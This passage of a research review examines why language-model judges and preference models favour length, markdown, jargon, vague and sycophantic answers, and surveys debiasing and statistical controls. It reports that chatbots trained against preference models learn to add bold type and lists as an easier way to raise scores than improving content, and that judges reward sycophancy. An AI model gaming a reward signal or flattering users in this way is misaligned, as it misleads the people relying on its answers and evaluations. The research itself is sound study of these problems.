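Format bias comes largely from the comparisons that developers use to train preference models, and changing that training can almost remove it. The source of length bias is less clear. Judges may also favour text because it is easy for them to predict, which would help machine text even when it contains no markdown. Prompting can weaken these preferences, but a prompt that works for one judge or feature may not work for another.

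### What preference models learn from annotators

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) searched training data for the source of five preferences: for length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user) and vagueness (many general claims in place of a few specific ones). For example, a specific answer about the benefits of exercise might explain that it reduces fat around the organs and so lowers the risk of diabetes, while a vague one might say that it helps with weight and well-being.

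To make controlled pairs, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites with each other so that accidental effects of rewriting, such as smoother grammar, would appear in both texts. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority's choice served as the human baseline. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these were answers to technical questions.

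The four preference models in the study chose the longer version in 60.1% of pairs on average, while people chose it in 33.7%. The models chose the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people chose it in 20.9%. The models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, about as often as people did.

That last result is hard to reconcile with Soumik's two readers, who chose markdown only 57% of the time. Majority voting exaggerates a preference, but not enough to explain the difference. If three readers vote independently, each has to choose the structured version about 80% of the time for the majority to choose it in 90% of pairs. The questions may matter more, since Bharadwaj and colleagues used short, single-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena, whereas a fifth of Soumik's asked for creative writing.

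Three prompted judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Some of this disagreement reflects the human readers' own uncertainty. The agreement rate for the length pairs implies that all three readers agreed on only about one pair in six, excluding ties and three-way splits. For vagueness, they agreed on more than half of the pairs, so the models' preference for vague answers is better established.

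#### From annotators' choices to a model's preference

All four preference models learned from the same collection of comparisons, Skywork. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one answer was a list, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. A model that learns to predict these choices can pick up lists and jargon as signs of a good answer, even if annotators chose those answers for their content.

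Bharadwaj and colleagues then measured how strongly each feature correlated with the preferred answer in the controlled pairs. The correlation averaged −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a preference model, so the model tended to score answers with these features higher, while people slightly preferred answers without them.

This account fits some features better than others. Annotators' choices could easily have taught the models to favor lists, but people favored lists as much as the models did in the controlled pairs. The models had a stronger preference for jargon than people did, though the training data favored it only slightly (54.4%). For length, vagueness and sycophancy, the correlations in the training sample were close to people's in the controlled pairs, so they don't explain why the models favored long and vague answers more than people did.

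A similar mechanism could explain part of the penalty for hedging. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that annotators mildly disliked weakeners (phrases that express uncertainty) and that a preference model penalised them heavily.

### Adding and removing formatted examples

The evidence is stronger for formatting because Zhang and colleagues changed the training data and measured the result. They trained a small Llama 3 chatbot as a preference model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers scored by GPT-4. The model chose the bold version of otherwise identical answers 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%. When they deleted every training pair that contained bold type or lists, these figures fell to 49.0% and 52.5%.

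GPT-4's choices in UltraFeedback favoured formatting less than its choices in a comparable dataset did, yet the preference model trained on the UltraFeedback choices was strongly biased towards formatting. A mild bias in the labels can evidently become a strong one in the trained model.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues started with data that lacked the formatting in question and added a few pairs of answers that differed only in that formatting, with the formatted answer marked as better. The table shows how often the resulting models preferred the formatted answer.

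| Biased pairs added | Bold preferred | List preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | not tested | 79.5% |

Adding 0.70%, at most about 500 pairs, was enough to produce a strong bias towards bold type. These pairs were unusually effective because a model can predict the preferred answer in them only by rewarding the formatting. In ordinary data, formatting varies along with content, so the same number of pairs would probably teach a weaker preference.

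Zhang and colleagues also used their preference models to train chatbots, which then wrote more bold type and lists, even with the preference model whose training data contained no formatting. Adding bold type is an easier way to raise a score than improving the content. Formatting increased more when the chatbot kept producing new answers for the preference model to score. With that method, 20,000 prompts increased formatting about as much as 60,000 did with a fixed set of answers.

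The same preference data can therefore affect both the judge and the text it judges. Preference models learn from the data to reward formatting, and chatbots trained with those models learn to produce it.

### Retraining preference models

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove the preferences by adding training examples in which the answer with the feature is rejected, a method known as counterfactual data augmentation. They took comparisons in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference labels. They then trained the preference models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per feature, sometimes mixed with ordinary comparisons.

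The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often the models and people chose the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general accuracy test for preference models, hardly changed.

The results differed by feature. The changes below are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

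| Feature | Change in how often models chose the version with more of it | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The method clearly worked for vagueness and jargon. The models also chose long answers less often, but the study can't show that their judgments on length moved closer to people's. For structure and sycophancy, the models' disagreement with people may have risen slightly. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the models had favoured structure only as much as people did, and had favoured sycophancy less than people did.

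Overcorrection is a predictable risk, because the response with the feature is always the rejected one in the new pairs. These pairs can teach a model that lists are bad, but not when a list is useful. The test may also overstate how well the method works, since GPT-4o made both the training pairs and the test pairs with similar instructions.

Zhang and colleagues changed the preference model so that it gives each answer two scores, one for quality and one for formatting, and adds them to predict which answer wins. They train the quality score to be uncorrelated with the amount of bold type and the number of list items, and the formatting score to be strongly correlated with them. After training, the model judges new answers by the quality score alone.

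This cut the preference for bold type from 89.0% to 50.5%, and for lists from 92.5% to 53.0%. On RewardBench, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in ordinary chat and 0.2 points in safety, but rose from 71.4% to 72.8% in difficult chat and from 85.1% to 89.7% in reasoning. Deleting the formatted pairs removed the bias equally well, but discarded 57% of the training data and lowered accuracy in all four categories by about 4 to 8 points.

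So training can nearly eliminate format bias without an obvious loss of accuracy. But 50% may not be the right target. If readers prefer a list for some questions, a preference model that never rewards lists won't match their preferences.

### Do judges prefer text that they find predictable?

Preference data may not be the only cause. According to the familiarity account, judges favour text that resembles what they would write themselves. The usual measure of this is perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. For an answer x of N tokens to a prompt q,

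perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | q, x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

The sum runs over all the tokens in the answer. If the model gives each token that actually comes next a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. If each probability is one quarter, the perplexity is 4.

Leaving out the prompt can make short texts look unpredictable, because the model has no context for predicting the first few words. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026), a story consisting of the single word "Silence" had a perplexity of about 490 without the prompt. Measuring perplexity this way could therefore make a judge's preference for long text look like a preference for predictable text.

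Machine text tends to have lower perplexity than human text, so the first condition for an explanation holds, at least on average. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026), GPT-2 perplexity averaged 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text in a sample of 200. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports lower perplexity for machine-written passages in all 12 document collections it examined. The gap ranged from about 10% in several collections to more than 40% in one collection of financial questions.

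#### Judges' verdicts and perplexity

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed familiarity as an explanation for self-preference. They used 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations in which people had compared two chatbots' answers. GPT-4 agreed with people in 94.5% of the pairs where people preferred GPT-4's answer, but in only 42.5% of those where they preferred the other chatbot's. This 52-point gap was the largest among eight judges. Voters' mistakes may inflate it, as they can with Saito and colleagues' measure of verbosity bias, because people had preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs.

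Wataoka and colleagues then grouped pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared how often judges and people chose each one. Four of the six open models they tested, including two versions of Vicuna, favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than people did, as did later Llama models.

At a given difference in perplexity, the same four models chose their own answers about as often as other chatbots' answers. Wataoka and colleagues conclude that self-preference may be a preference for familiar text, since a model's own answers usually have low perplexity for it. If so, a judge could favour machine text in general, including text from unrelated models.

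Wataoka and colleagues could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference. Its disagreements with people often concerned style. When a user asked for a list of blue items, GPT-4 began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred the plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that advanced judges may reward answers that follow their own policies, which is a different explanation from predictability.

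#### How much does familiarity explain?

Later studies suggest that familiarity explains at most part of these preferences. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), four families of open models judged one another's answers. On average, an answer received 6.7 percentage points more support from judges in its own family than from other judges. Judges had a perplexity of about 2 on text from their own family and about 4 on text from other families.

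When Awuni and colleagues added predictability to a statistical model that already accounted for quality and length, the same-family effect shrank by 61%. They warn that this doesn't mean predictability causes 61% of the effect. They also did not measure markdown, lists or hedging separately, so predictability may be a proxy for surface features common in a family's writing.

A preference also remains when predictability is similar. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) measured self-preference within the quarter of outputs most predictable to each judge. The ratio, where 1 means no bias, was 1.48 on a coding benchmark but only 1.03 on a medical one. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studied a judge comparing answers in different languages, the correlation between the judge's preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3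 to −0.4. Squaring those figures shows that the difference accounts for about 9% to 16% of the variation in preference.

### Could both accounts be true?

Preference training could produce both effects at once. Suppose annotators often choose lists. A chatbot trained to satisfy them will write more lists and assign them higher probability. When the same model serves as a judge, it may reward lists because it learned that people choose them, but those lists will also have low perplexity. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) finds that both the style of an answer and the judge's later training affect self-preference, which is consistent with a mixture of the two effects.

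To tell the accounts apart, researchers would need pairs of answers in which the one with more formatting has less predictable wording. For example, one answer about basil could use bullet points and unusual but clear wording, and the other could give the same advice in stock phrases without bullets. A judge that has learned to reward lists should choose the bulleted answer, and a judge that rewards familiar text should choose the plain one.

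Such pairs are hard to make because unusual wording is often worse. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to vary the predictability of short stories while holding quality constant. But making the stories less predictable also damaged some of them, which left too few usable pairs for a clean comparison.

In the experiment with added bold type, the extra pairs taught a model to rank bold answers higher but did not train it to predict bold text. Familiarity therefore probably can't explain why its preference for bold rose from 57.5% to 88.0%. This is an inference, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure perplexity.

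#### Following judges through training

Nik Khah and Bahreini's main experiment tests whether training makes judges favour predictable text. They followed two families of open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through training on example answers and then training on preferences. At each stage, the model wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

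Training made the models' writing more predictable. Surprisal per token, measured with a base model from the other family, was 7% to 9% lower in the trained OLMo-2 models' stories than in their base model's, and 24% to 25% lower in the trained Zephyr models' stories. But training barely changed the models' preferences as judges. With length held equal, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point in the main estimates, though the data are consistent with growth of up to about 5 points in the pairs that differed most.

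Training did make the judges more sensitive to length and to the order of the stories. This fits the view that judges learn to reward particular features better than the view that they learn to prefer predictable text in general. The evidence covers only models with 7 billion parameters and stories that language models wrote from ten prompts. A preference for predictable text could also exist before this training begins. OLMo-2's base model showed a slight preference of this kind, but Zephyr's did not.

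### Changing the prompt

Many people who use a judge can't retrain it, so they have to change the prompt or correct the win rates statistically. Soumik compared several prompts and ways of combining verdicts. Asking the judge for step-by-step analysis before its verdict lowered the format-bias score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Both still favoured markdown much more than Soumik's two human readers, whose 57% preference for markdown would be a score of 0.14.

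No strategy lowered length bias in every judge, and step-by-step analysis did not make any judge less likely to prefer the longer answer. Combining the analysis with a scoring rubric and showing the answers in both orders lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 0.40 to 0.32, but raised Llama's from 0.44 to 0.56.

A method can also increase a judge's agreement with people without reducing its bias toward markdown. The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but Claude's format-bias score also rose, from 0.68 to 0.73.

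Counting inconsistent verdicts as ties, the standard remedy for position bias, can reduce accuracy. On LLMBar, a set of pairs with one clearly better answer and one superficially attractive one, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3%. A tie is always wrong in such pairs, so the rule discards correct verdicts. Step-by-step analysis did not lower accuracy there, and it raised Claude's from 74.0% to 87.0%.

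#### Asking the judge to check itself

Yin and colleagues tested two prompts that name the bias. Bias-aware prompting warns the judge before it decides, for example by telling it not to favour an answer because it is longer. In self-debiasing, the judge gives a verdict as usual, analyses whether a named bias influenced that verdict, and then reconsiders it using the analysis.

The table shows how often each judge chose the wrong answer when that answer was longer, professionally formatted or assertive.

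| Judge | Feature of the wrong answer | Standard prompt | Warning | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | Longer | 23.6% | 24.6% | 8.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Formatted | 8.8% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Assertive | 7.2% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Longer | 5.0% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Formatted | 4.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Assertive | 7.6% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
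| Claude Opus 4.6 | Longer | 6.0% | 4.8% | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Formatted | 2.4% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Assertive | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% |

Self-debiasing reduced errors in every row. The largest reduction was about 15 percentage points, for Gemma on longer answers. Warnings reduced two judges' errors on assertive answers but slightly increased all three judges' errors on formatted ones. Across seven biases and three judges, self-debiasing improved 20 of 21 results. The exception was gpt-oss-120b's consistency when the order changed, which fell from 80.0% to 78.2%.

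Prompting seems to reduce length bias more when the prompt names it. When Yin and colleagues asked Claude only to look for "any systematic bias", its error rate on longer answers fell from 6.0% to 5.2%. With a list of all seven biases, it fell to 2.2%, so the user doesn't need to know in advance which one is present.

A judge can still misidentify the reason for its verdict. In one example, Claude flagged that an answer relied on a fraudulent paper linking vaccines to autism, but attributed its choice to the answer's relevance and kept the verdict. When answers contained invented citations, a warning beforehand worked better than self-debiasing for all three judges.

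The method requires two more passes per verdict, which makes it slower and more expensive. Its effect on ordinary comparisons is also unknown. In the length, formatting and confidence tests, the answer with the feature being tested was always wrong, so a judge that penalized long or formatted answers too heavily would appear to improve. Detecting this overcorrection would require pairs in which the longer or better-formatted answer is right. The test questions also had correct answers, so the gains may not carry over to stories or product descriptions, where the judge has no clear error to find.

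## How can a surface feature be separated from quality?

Researchers separate a surface feature from quality mainly by estimating its effect with a regression, comparing only texts that have similar amounts of it, or rewriting a text to change the feature. Each method estimates how a judge would choose if the feature were equal. None of them alone shows that the feature's effect was a bias, because extra length or structure can also help the reader.

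### Regression: length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval compares each chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what a chatbot's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit this model to the judge's verdicts:

P(judge prefers chatbot m to baseline b) = logistic( θ_m − θ_b + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x )

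The logistic function turns log-odds into a probability, as in the formula for preference models. The three parts inside it are:

- **Model.** θ_m − θ_b is the general advantage of the chatbot over the baseline.
- **Length.** d is the length of the chatbot's answer minus the length of the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the judge's response to it. The function tanh levels off at −1 and +1, so each extra sentence matters less as the gap grows.
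- **Instruction.** γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x, and the ψ terms allow difficulty to affect the two models differently.

When two answers are equally long, d is zero and so is the length term. So after fitting the model, Dubois and colleagues delete that term, recalculate the probability for every instruction, and average the results. They collect no new answers or verdicts, so the length-controlled win rate is a prediction of how often the judge would prefer the chatbot's answer if both answers were equally long.

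To test the method, they told several chatbots to be either as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows the win rates in per cent.

| Chatbot | Raw: brief | Raw: ordinary | Raw: detailed | Controlled: brief | Controlled: ordinary | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.7 | 23.2 |
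| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 | 30.3 |

The gap between brief and detailed answers shrank from 41 percentage points to 10 for GPT-4 Turbo, but only from 15 to 12 for Claude 2.1. Some gap may be justified, since a brief answer may leave out something the user needed. Dubois and colleagues prefer a stable score because most people read a benchmark as a measure of the model, not of the prompt.

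Length control also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 chatbots closer to the ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the judge had been rewarding length more than people did, although the improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The regression can fail badly when short answers are also bad. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Because nearly all the losing answers were short, the regression attributed their losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length. A penalty on large values of φ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

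Benchmarks still use length control. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports that Arena-Hard-v2's built-in length control lowered one model's score on the hard prompts from 20.40 to 17.30, with the same answers and verdicts.

### Chatbot Arena's style control

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots with a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a strength β and predicts the winner of a comparison from the difference between two strengths. In 2024 LMSYS, the group that ran the site, added terms for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the model:

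P(A beats B) = logistic( β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄ )

The four z terms cover length, headings, bold type and lists. Each is the difference between the two answers' counts divided by the sum of those counts, then rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so a 20-token gap matters much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40.

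| Terms in the model | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | n/a | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Length mattered most. An advantage of one standard deviation in relative length raised a 50% chance of winning to about 56%. When the statistical model included all four terms, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

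These coefficients describe human preferences, because LMSYS fitted the model to users' votes. They provide a baseline for comparison with a language-model judge's coefficients, but they can't show that the judge is biased.

#### Judges and people in one model

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, put human and language-model graders in the same regression and give each grader its own response to length. For pairs of one machine text and one human text, shown in random order, a simple version would be

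log-odds(grader g picks the machine text) = α_g + λ_g × d

Here d is the machine text's length minus the human text's, λ_g is the grader's response to length, and α_g is the grader's preference for machine text at equal length. The difference α_judge − α_people is the gap between judge and people that length doesn't explain. Fitting both graders together gives a margin of error for that gap. *Skewed Score* uses simulated data in all its examples, so it provides a method but doesn't estimate any real judge's bias.

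### Matching

In matching, the researcher compares only texts of similar length and discards or replaces the rest, so no formula is needed for how length affects the verdict. AdapAlpaca does this with reference answers written to several lengths. *JudgeBench* (2024) draws the right and the wrong answer in each pair from the same model, which brings their average lengths to 562 and 561 tokens. But equal averages don't guarantee equal lengths within each pair, and pairs from a single model can't show whether a judge prefers machine text to human text.

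A cruder form of matching splits the comparisons into those where the chatbot's answer is longer and those where it is shorter, then averages the two win rates. It needs enough comparisons in both groups. If a chatbot nearly always writes more than the baseline, its few shorter answers determine half of the result. When Dubois and colleagues tried the truncation trick on this measure, it raised GPT-4's win rate by 40.8 points.

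Matching on one property can also unbalance another. An early version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark of how much judges depend on the wording of their prompts, had two groups of pairs with matched lengths, but annotators were unanimous on 16% of the pairs in one group and 54% in the other. A judge that was unusually good at close calls would have looked length-biased. In the corrected set, always picking the longer answer is right on 50.8% of the preference questions, so a judge gains almost nothing by following length.

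### Rewriting, and why RATE does it twice

A language model can rewrite a text to change a single feature, but it usually changes other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for this when measuring what a preference model rewards. They want the average treatment effect,

E[ R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀) ]

where R is the preference model's score for an answer to prompt x, and y₁ and y₀ are versions of the same answer with and without the feature, alike in every other respect. Nobody can observe such perfect pairs, so a rewriter has to approximate them.

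One example uses a feature that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. A review that started with a vowel and was full of typing errors scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the errors without being asked, and the new version scored −5.6. Comparing the two texts suggests that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points, when the typing errors actually caused the difference.

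GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite so that it started with a vowel again, and this version also scored −5.6. Both rewrites are free of errors, and the difference between them is zero, which is the right answer. RATE always compares two texts that have been through the rewriter:

- for an answer that has the feature, R(removed, then restored) − R(removed);
- for an answer that lacks it, R(added) − R(added, then removed).

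Reber and colleagues tested this by adding more and more typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. Comparing originals with single rewrites and comparing the two groups' average scores both gave an increasingly negative estimate for the effect of starting with a vowel. RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

The method is sure to work only if the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the feature, and if they shift the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Correcting typing errors is a side effect that fits both assumptions well. Rewriting for length may not satisfy both, because a model can drop a fact when it shortens an answer and invent one when it lengthens an answer.

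When Reber and colleagues applied RATE to leading preference models, they found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. They suggest that much of the apparent length bias comes from the plain comparison. Long answers in ordinary datasets differ from short ones in other ways that the models reward.

The size of the effect also depends on the instruction. "Make this longer" could produce filler or useful detail, and a preference model may score them differently. Adding a feature can have a different effect from removing it, so a researcher should decide whether to add bullet points to human texts or remove them from machine texts.

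Bharadwaj and colleagues compared two rewrites for the same reason Reber and colleagues did. Soumik's length test instead compared each original answer with a version that Gemini had expanded, so the judges may have responded to other changes Gemini made.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge picks the machine text in 75% of pairs (log-odds of 1.10), and the machine text is always longer by the same amount. Suppose a regression estimates that this extra length adds 0.50 to the log-odds. At equal length, the log-odds would be 1.10 − 0.50 = 0.60, so the judge would pick the machine text about 65% of the time. Length accounts for 0.50 / 1.10, or 45%, of the preference measured in log-odds.

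But any part of the 0.50 that comes from rewarding useful information isn't bias. The table shows how the result changes with the size of that part.

| Useful part of the length effect | Bias | Log-odds without the bias | Machine text chosen | Share of the preference due to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 65% | 45% |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 69% | 27% |
| 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 73% | 9% |
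| 0.50 | 0 | 1.10 | 75% | 0% |

The verdicts are the same in every row, so no regression on them can show which row is right, and we need other evidence. Pairs with pure filler, such as Soumik's, show whether a judge rewards extra words that carry no information. We can also use human choices to estimate what the extra length is worth to readers. If their response to it is 0.20, and we take that as its value to them, the second row applies and the judge's excess is 0.30. But length can sway readers too, in which case 0.20 overstates its value.

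With a human baseline, we also need to explain only the gap between the judge's preference for machine text and people's. If people pick the machine text 60% of the time (log-odds of 0.41), that gap is 0.69 in log-odds, and the judge's stronger response to length than people's explains 0.30 of it, or 43%.

### What can mislead

#### Removing quality along with style

Machine authorship may lead to longer text, and longer text may lead to a higher score. Length is then a mediator, a step on the path from cause to effect. Holding length fixed removes every part of the effect that passes through it, including the part due to better content.

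*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) suppressed an internal pattern associated with empathy in a chatbot, and a GPT-4o judge's score for one kind of empathy fell by 0.40 points. With length held fixed, the drop was 0.13 points and no longer statistically significant. The judge gave about 0.0067 points per extra word, so some of the original drop may have come from shorter replies. But a chatbot that shows less empathy may also write less because it has less to say, and adjusting for length would hide that real change. The study therefore relied on a separate classifier that did not reward length, whose scores still fell after the adjustment.

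#### Too little overlap

If human texts are nearly always shorter, the data contain few comparisons at equal length. For the short factual questions in Guo and colleagues' corpus, matching answers by length would leave only people's longest answers and ChatGPT's shortest, which may be unusual in other ways. A regression could still estimate the preference at equal length, but the estimate would depend on very few actual pairs and on how length is assumed to affect preference.

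In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a dataset for comparing ways of assessing quality, the text designed to be better was also longer in 99.3% of the human comparisons. People chose that text 66.9% of the time, but those choices alone can't show whether they were responding to length or quality. *JudgmentBench* therefore reversed the lengths and asked returning annotators to judge again. In a simple model, the preference for the better text is Q + L before the reversal and Q − L after it, where L is the contribution of length and Q is everything else. Half the sum of the two preferences gives Q, and half the difference gives L. The same calculation can separate the effect of answer order when two answers are swapped.

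Unlike swapping the order of two texts, reversing their lengths requires writing new ones. Shortening the better text may remove useful analysis, and L then includes that loss. The researchers therefore don't interpret L as a pure length bias.

#### Coefficients that shift when terms are added

In a logistic regression, adding length as a predictor can change the coefficient for machine text even if machine texts are not longer than human ones on average. Statisticians call this noncollapsibility.

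In another invented example, a judge's log-odds of choosing the machine text are 0.60 when both texts are the same length. The machine text is much longer in half the pairs, which adds 2.0 to the log-odds, and the human text is much longer in the other half, which subtracts 2.0. The judge picks the machine text 93% of the time when it is longer and 20% of the time when it is shorter, or 56% overall. The regression gives log-odds of 0.26 without a length term and 0.60 with one. The coefficient more than doubles even though length gave neither side an overall advantage, because converting an average probability to log-odds doesn't give the average of the individual log-odds.

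Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, describe a randomised treatment that multiplies the odds of an outcome by 10 at every value of another variable. When they average over that variable, the treatment appears to multiply the odds by only about 1.6.

The change in a coefficient is therefore a poor measure of how much a feature explains. *Noncollapsibility and its role in quantifying confounding bias in logistic regression* (Schuster, Twisk and colleagues, 2021) found in simulations that this change could be too large or too small. The subtraction in the worked example (1.10 − 0.50) is exact only because the length difference was the same in every pair. If the difference varied, the coefficient would usually fall by less than length's true contribution.

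One remedy is to compare average probabilities instead of coefficients. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) keeps each pair's actual length difference, switches only the feature of interest in the fitted model, and averages the change in the predicted chance of winning. For authorship in the invented example, this method gives the machine text an average 56% chance of winning, the same as the raw rate, which correctly shows that length explained none of the preference. Schuster and colleagues recommend weighting the data to balance the groups on length, then fitting the model without a length term.

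#### Which terms to include

A regression can adjust only for features that someone has measured. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. In a study of machine text, the effect of any unmeasured feature stays in the residual preference and can be mistaken for a preference for machine authorship itself.

The lists of terms have grown since 2024. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added a control for emotional tone to Chatbot Arena. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard that also adjusts for how long each answer takes to load. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, added two more terms in May 2026 for votes cast during ordinary chats, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). One adjusts for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage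 for chatbots from the company whose chatbot wrote the earlier turns. A set of terms may suit only one kind of task. In August 2025 the site returned its search leaderboard to a model without style terms, because style affected those votes differently.

Features that nearly always rise and fall together are also hard to separate, because the data contain little information about which one matters. The estimate for each feature then depends on which other features the statistical model includes. In LMSYS's table, the coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once length is included.

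The French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analysed show the same pattern in more detail. The table gives the change in an answer's odds of winning for an advantage of one standard deviation, after accounting for which chatbots wrote the answers.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With formatting, length and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headings | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
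| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emojis | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |

The last column uses about 10,000 fewer votes because some answers lacked the language measures, but the figure for bold still falls from 20.4% to 11.0% when the same votes are used throughout. Depending on which terms the model includes, a researcher could truthfully report that lists raise the odds of winning by 17% or that they have no clear association with winning. Noncollapsibility probably doesn't explain why the estimates shrink, since by itself it would raise them as terms are added.

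In the full model, vocabulary variety has the largest positive association with winning, and LMSYS's 2024 model leaves it out. Answers with more varied vocabulary, measured by the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, had 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 8.3% for longer answers.

The rankings also depend on which features the adjustment includes. GPT-5.3 rose 18 places when Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting alone, and 43 when they added length and language. The model gpt-oss-120b fell 19 places under the first adjustment and 48 under the second. The full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places.

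The votes don't show which ranking is best. The chatbots that used the most formatting fell furthest after the formatting adjustment, with a correlation of −0.98 between the two. This confirms that the adjustment worked as designed, but not that it removed a bias. The full adjustment lowered the ranking's correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index further than the formatting adjustment did, to 0.635, though this drop could also be due to chance. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, and running experiments that vary an answer's presentation but not its content.

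## How much of the preference for machine text remains after controls?

In some comparisons, language-model judges prefer machine text more than people do, and length and markdown can't explain much of the difference. The clearest case is a comparison of paper abstracts of similar length, where judges chose GPT-4's version 78% of the time and people chose it 61%. But in a test of literary style, judges had no overall preference for GPT-4's text. None of these studies measured length, formatting, confidence and hedging together, so they can't show how much of the preference would remain if all four were equal.

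### Products, paper abstracts and films

Laurito and colleagues collected 109 product descriptions from a shopping website, 100 abstracts of scientific papers and 250 film plot summaries from Wikipedia. Five language models, all from 2024 or earlier, wrote their own versions, and the same five then acted as judges. The prompts asked the judge to recommend a product, a paper for a literature review or a film to buy, not to say which text was better.

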